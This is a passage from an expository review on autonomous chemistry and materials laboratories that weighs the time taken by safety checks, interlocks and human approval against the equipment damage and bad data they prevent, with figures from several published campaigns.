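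Injury to people should be excluded when weighing the time checks take against the damage they prevent. Hours of instrument time cannot compensate an injured person, and if injuries were included, high productivity could justify almost any risk to a laboratory's staff. Fixed limits and interlocks have to protect people, and they stay in place even when they take more instrument time than they save by preventing equipment damage.

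### What working laboratories report

The highest published speeds come from narrow, repetitive tasks. *Infrastructure First* (2026) cites an automated system that made up to 6,048 thin films a day, and estimates that a chemist working by hand rarely exceeds about ten organic reactions a day. Sisson reports that the A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but does not define the measure. According to *AI for Science in Space*, the A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days for its 2023 paper and made 36 of 57 target compounds, by the corrected count. That is about 21 experiments a day, and about ten experiments for each confirmed compound.

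Speed alone is a poor guide to how much of the day a laboratory works. *La Agente Óptima* accounts for all the time in one campaign, in which an agent optimised a reaction on a platform that pumps chemicals through narrow tubes. The campaign lasted 128 hours and completed 23 experiments. The platform was busy for 34 hours (27% of the time) and stopped for another 45 for hardware preparation. Most of the remaining 49 hours were nights. The agent's reasoning and tool calls took 2 hours and 16 minutes, and the operator sent 69 messages, an average of three per experiment.

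An extra hour of checking would have lengthened this campaign by less than 1%. If better safeguards allowed such a platform to run unattended at night, they could save far more time than they took.

*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a robot arm at the University of Notre Dame needed an operator's help. An agent wrote programs for the arm and stored them for later tasks. Its longest workflow, which prepared and tested two electrically conductive gels, took four hours, including 21 minutes waiting for the operator. Over all 14 runs that used the store, the agent spent 11% of the time waiting. It made 31 requests in about 11 hours, 16 of them to connect, disconnect or move a cable. The waits were short because the operator was at the bench, but with nobody there at night, a single cable request could have stopped the work until morning.

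Other groups report the longest time their systems ran without human help. *AgentChemist* (2026) describes a platform for titration and weighing that ran for up to eight hours without human intervention. In the Toronto campaign, the researcher sent no message for a similar length of time. Liu and colleagues also show that all 12 refused or deferred requests came in the first 52 minutes, when the researcher was still active and could respond quickly. *PREVENT* cites a mobile robot that worked for eight consecutive days with few interruptions. Because such robots can miss a dropped vial, a long uninterrupted run may contain unnoticed faults.

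Remote control could shorten the interruptions. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, eight people steered a robot arm around obstacles to a target. Fewer than half succeeded in their first two attempts, but all succeeded by the sixth. Successful attempts took 77 seconds on average, and about 40 after the researchers demonstrated a path, although practice may explain part of the improvement. In a separate test with simulated faults, operators moved a vial that the robot had left halfway through a transfer. A better control layout raised the success rate from 71% to 86%, a difference of only two trials out of 14. Remote rescue is quick enough that a false rejection wastes little time, but an untrained operator may cause a collision while intervening.

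These figures cannot be ranked against each other because they come from different tasks and count different things. Zhang and colleagues recommend always reporting throughput with the batch duration, the number of devices working in parallel, and the cost of failures and retries. They would switch a gate off to measure how much it slows the work, but only in simulation or on a test rig that has passed a risk assessment.

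### Lighter checks and the risks they bring

The easiest way to save time is to match each check to the hazard. The Notre Dame robot's control server rejects any joint movement faster than 30 degrees per second, while the agent's pouring instructions specify 8 degrees per second when the arm carries liquid. A 90-degree turn with liquid therefore takes about 11 seconds instead of 3, and other movements are not slowed. The risk is misclassifying an action. The server does not enforce the lower speed, so an agent that misidentified a full beaker as empty could move it at 30 degrees per second.

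Matching checks to hazards matters most for human approval, which is far slower than a software check. Suppose a person needs one minute per command and catches 60% of the damaging errors that the software missed. Under the earlier assumptions, reviewing all 10,000 commands takes 167 hours and saves about 60 hours. Reviewing only the 100 most hazardous commands takes less than two hours and saves about 30 hours if those commands contain half of the missed errors.

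Stored approvals for identical scripts avoid repeated simulations, but they can remain in use after the limits they were based on have changed, as at Duke. Stored programs have a similar benefit and risk. In Xu and colleagues' study, the last run of each repeated task took 22% to 59% less working time than the first. Under one stored rule, the robot stopped pouring 0.8 grams short of the target, because that much water still arrived after the stop command. Two runs later, the agent had to raise the figure to 1.2 grams. A laboratory should therefore record when and under what conditions it measured each stored value, and measure it again when those conditions change.

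Approving a whole plan replaces many interruptions with one. The main risk is that the plan becomes outdated while everyone still treats it as approved. A plan that allows many measurements can also slow the work. Liu and colleagues replayed their data with different limits on the number of measurements. When the limit was tight, the agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement. When it could measure all 28 samples, it worked through them in order and reached the best one at the 21st. They ran the 28-measurement version only once, so the delay may have been due to chance, but at 15 minutes per measurement it amounts to three and a half hours.

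Working with small quantities reduces the potential damage rather than the time spent on checks. Each reaction in the Toronto campaign contained about 2 micromoles of starting material in a total volume of 0.2 mL. A complete reaction would release 0.2 joules of heat, at the 100 kJ per mole assumed for the dosing robot, and warm the mixture by about 0.3 K.

A recipe that never warmed up in a 0.2 mL well may overheat when someone scales it up to a litre in a flask. In a vessel of the same shape, a litre of liquid has about one-seventeenth as much surface per millilitre as 0.2 mL, so it loses heat much more slowly.

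Trying a procedure on cheap instruments first, as Wattoo and colleagues did with their cardboard replica, keeps the expensive ones available. But a cheap instrument measures less accurately, so the planner may discard a good recipe or send a bad one to the expensive instrument.

A computer can avoid delaying the instrument by simulating the next step while the current one, such as a 15-minute measurement, is still running. Even if the instrument had to wait, a 2-second check would add only 0.2% to the measurement time. Stopping for the same check would matter more on a line that makes 6,048 films a day, or one every 14 seconds, because it would cut output by about 12%. The laboratory may change between the simulation and the real step, so the gate still has to compare the real state with the simulated one just before the step runs.

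Researchers can also investigate a suspicious result while later experiments continue. In *La Agente Óptima*, the first experiment gave a yield of exactly zero, which could have meant that either the reaction or the measurement had failed. The campaign continued while the agent, at the operator's request, examined the raw spectrum. It found a strong signal elsewhere but no peak where the product should have been, so the zero was probably real. A faulty measurement could have wasted the next experiments too, so the software was set to stop after five zero yields in a row. Five experiments take more than seven hours on this platform.

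### Does speed work against safety?

Some argue that heavy checks defeat the purpose of an autonomous laboratory, which is to learn from many quick experiments. Wattoo and colleagues designed their tool to protect equipment "without slowing down prototyping capabilities". *La Agente Óptima* argues that human intervention should not become the bottleneck, and cites a 2026 catalysis study by Cooper and colleagues in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, while an agent needed about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast. Slow checks also tempt people to approve requests without reading them or to leave a way to bypass the checks. This argument is convincing against routine human approval and checks with many false alarms, but much weaker against a 2-second automatic check on a reaction that takes an hour.

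The opposite view is that a broken instrument or a false result wastes more time than the checks would have taken. The catalysis study supports this view too. According to *La Agente Óptima*, the agent concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The human team spent 34.7 hours to the agent's one, but it tried more varied recipes and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two agent runs. When the Swiss proton accelerator ran at low intensity, only searches without safety limits lost time by stopping the beam.

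Lee and colleagues offer a better measure of progress than experiments per day. It combines the number of experiments in a given time, the information gained from each one, and how efficiently the laboratory turns data into knowledge. A check that slightly reduces the number of experiments can still speed up the research if it prevents bad data.

A third argument is that fast experiments can improve safety by revealing failures while they are still small. The Notre Dame robot detected its pouring error with a few grams of water, and the corrected program later poured the gel ingredients. In another run, which began without stored programs, the agent cracked a plastic dish used as a measuring cell, and the operator stopped the run after 48 minutes. Running ten times as many small experiments a day also builds a record of incident-free runs ten times as fast.

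This works only for failures that occur at small scale and that a person or instrument detects. If a person reviews the data once a week, a laboratory that works ten times as fast will base ten times as many experiments on an undetected error before the review. The record from small experiments also applies only at that scale. When a recipe moves from a 0.2 mL well to a litre flask, a failure can waste weeks instead of minutes, so the recipe needs the full set of checks again, however often it has already run.
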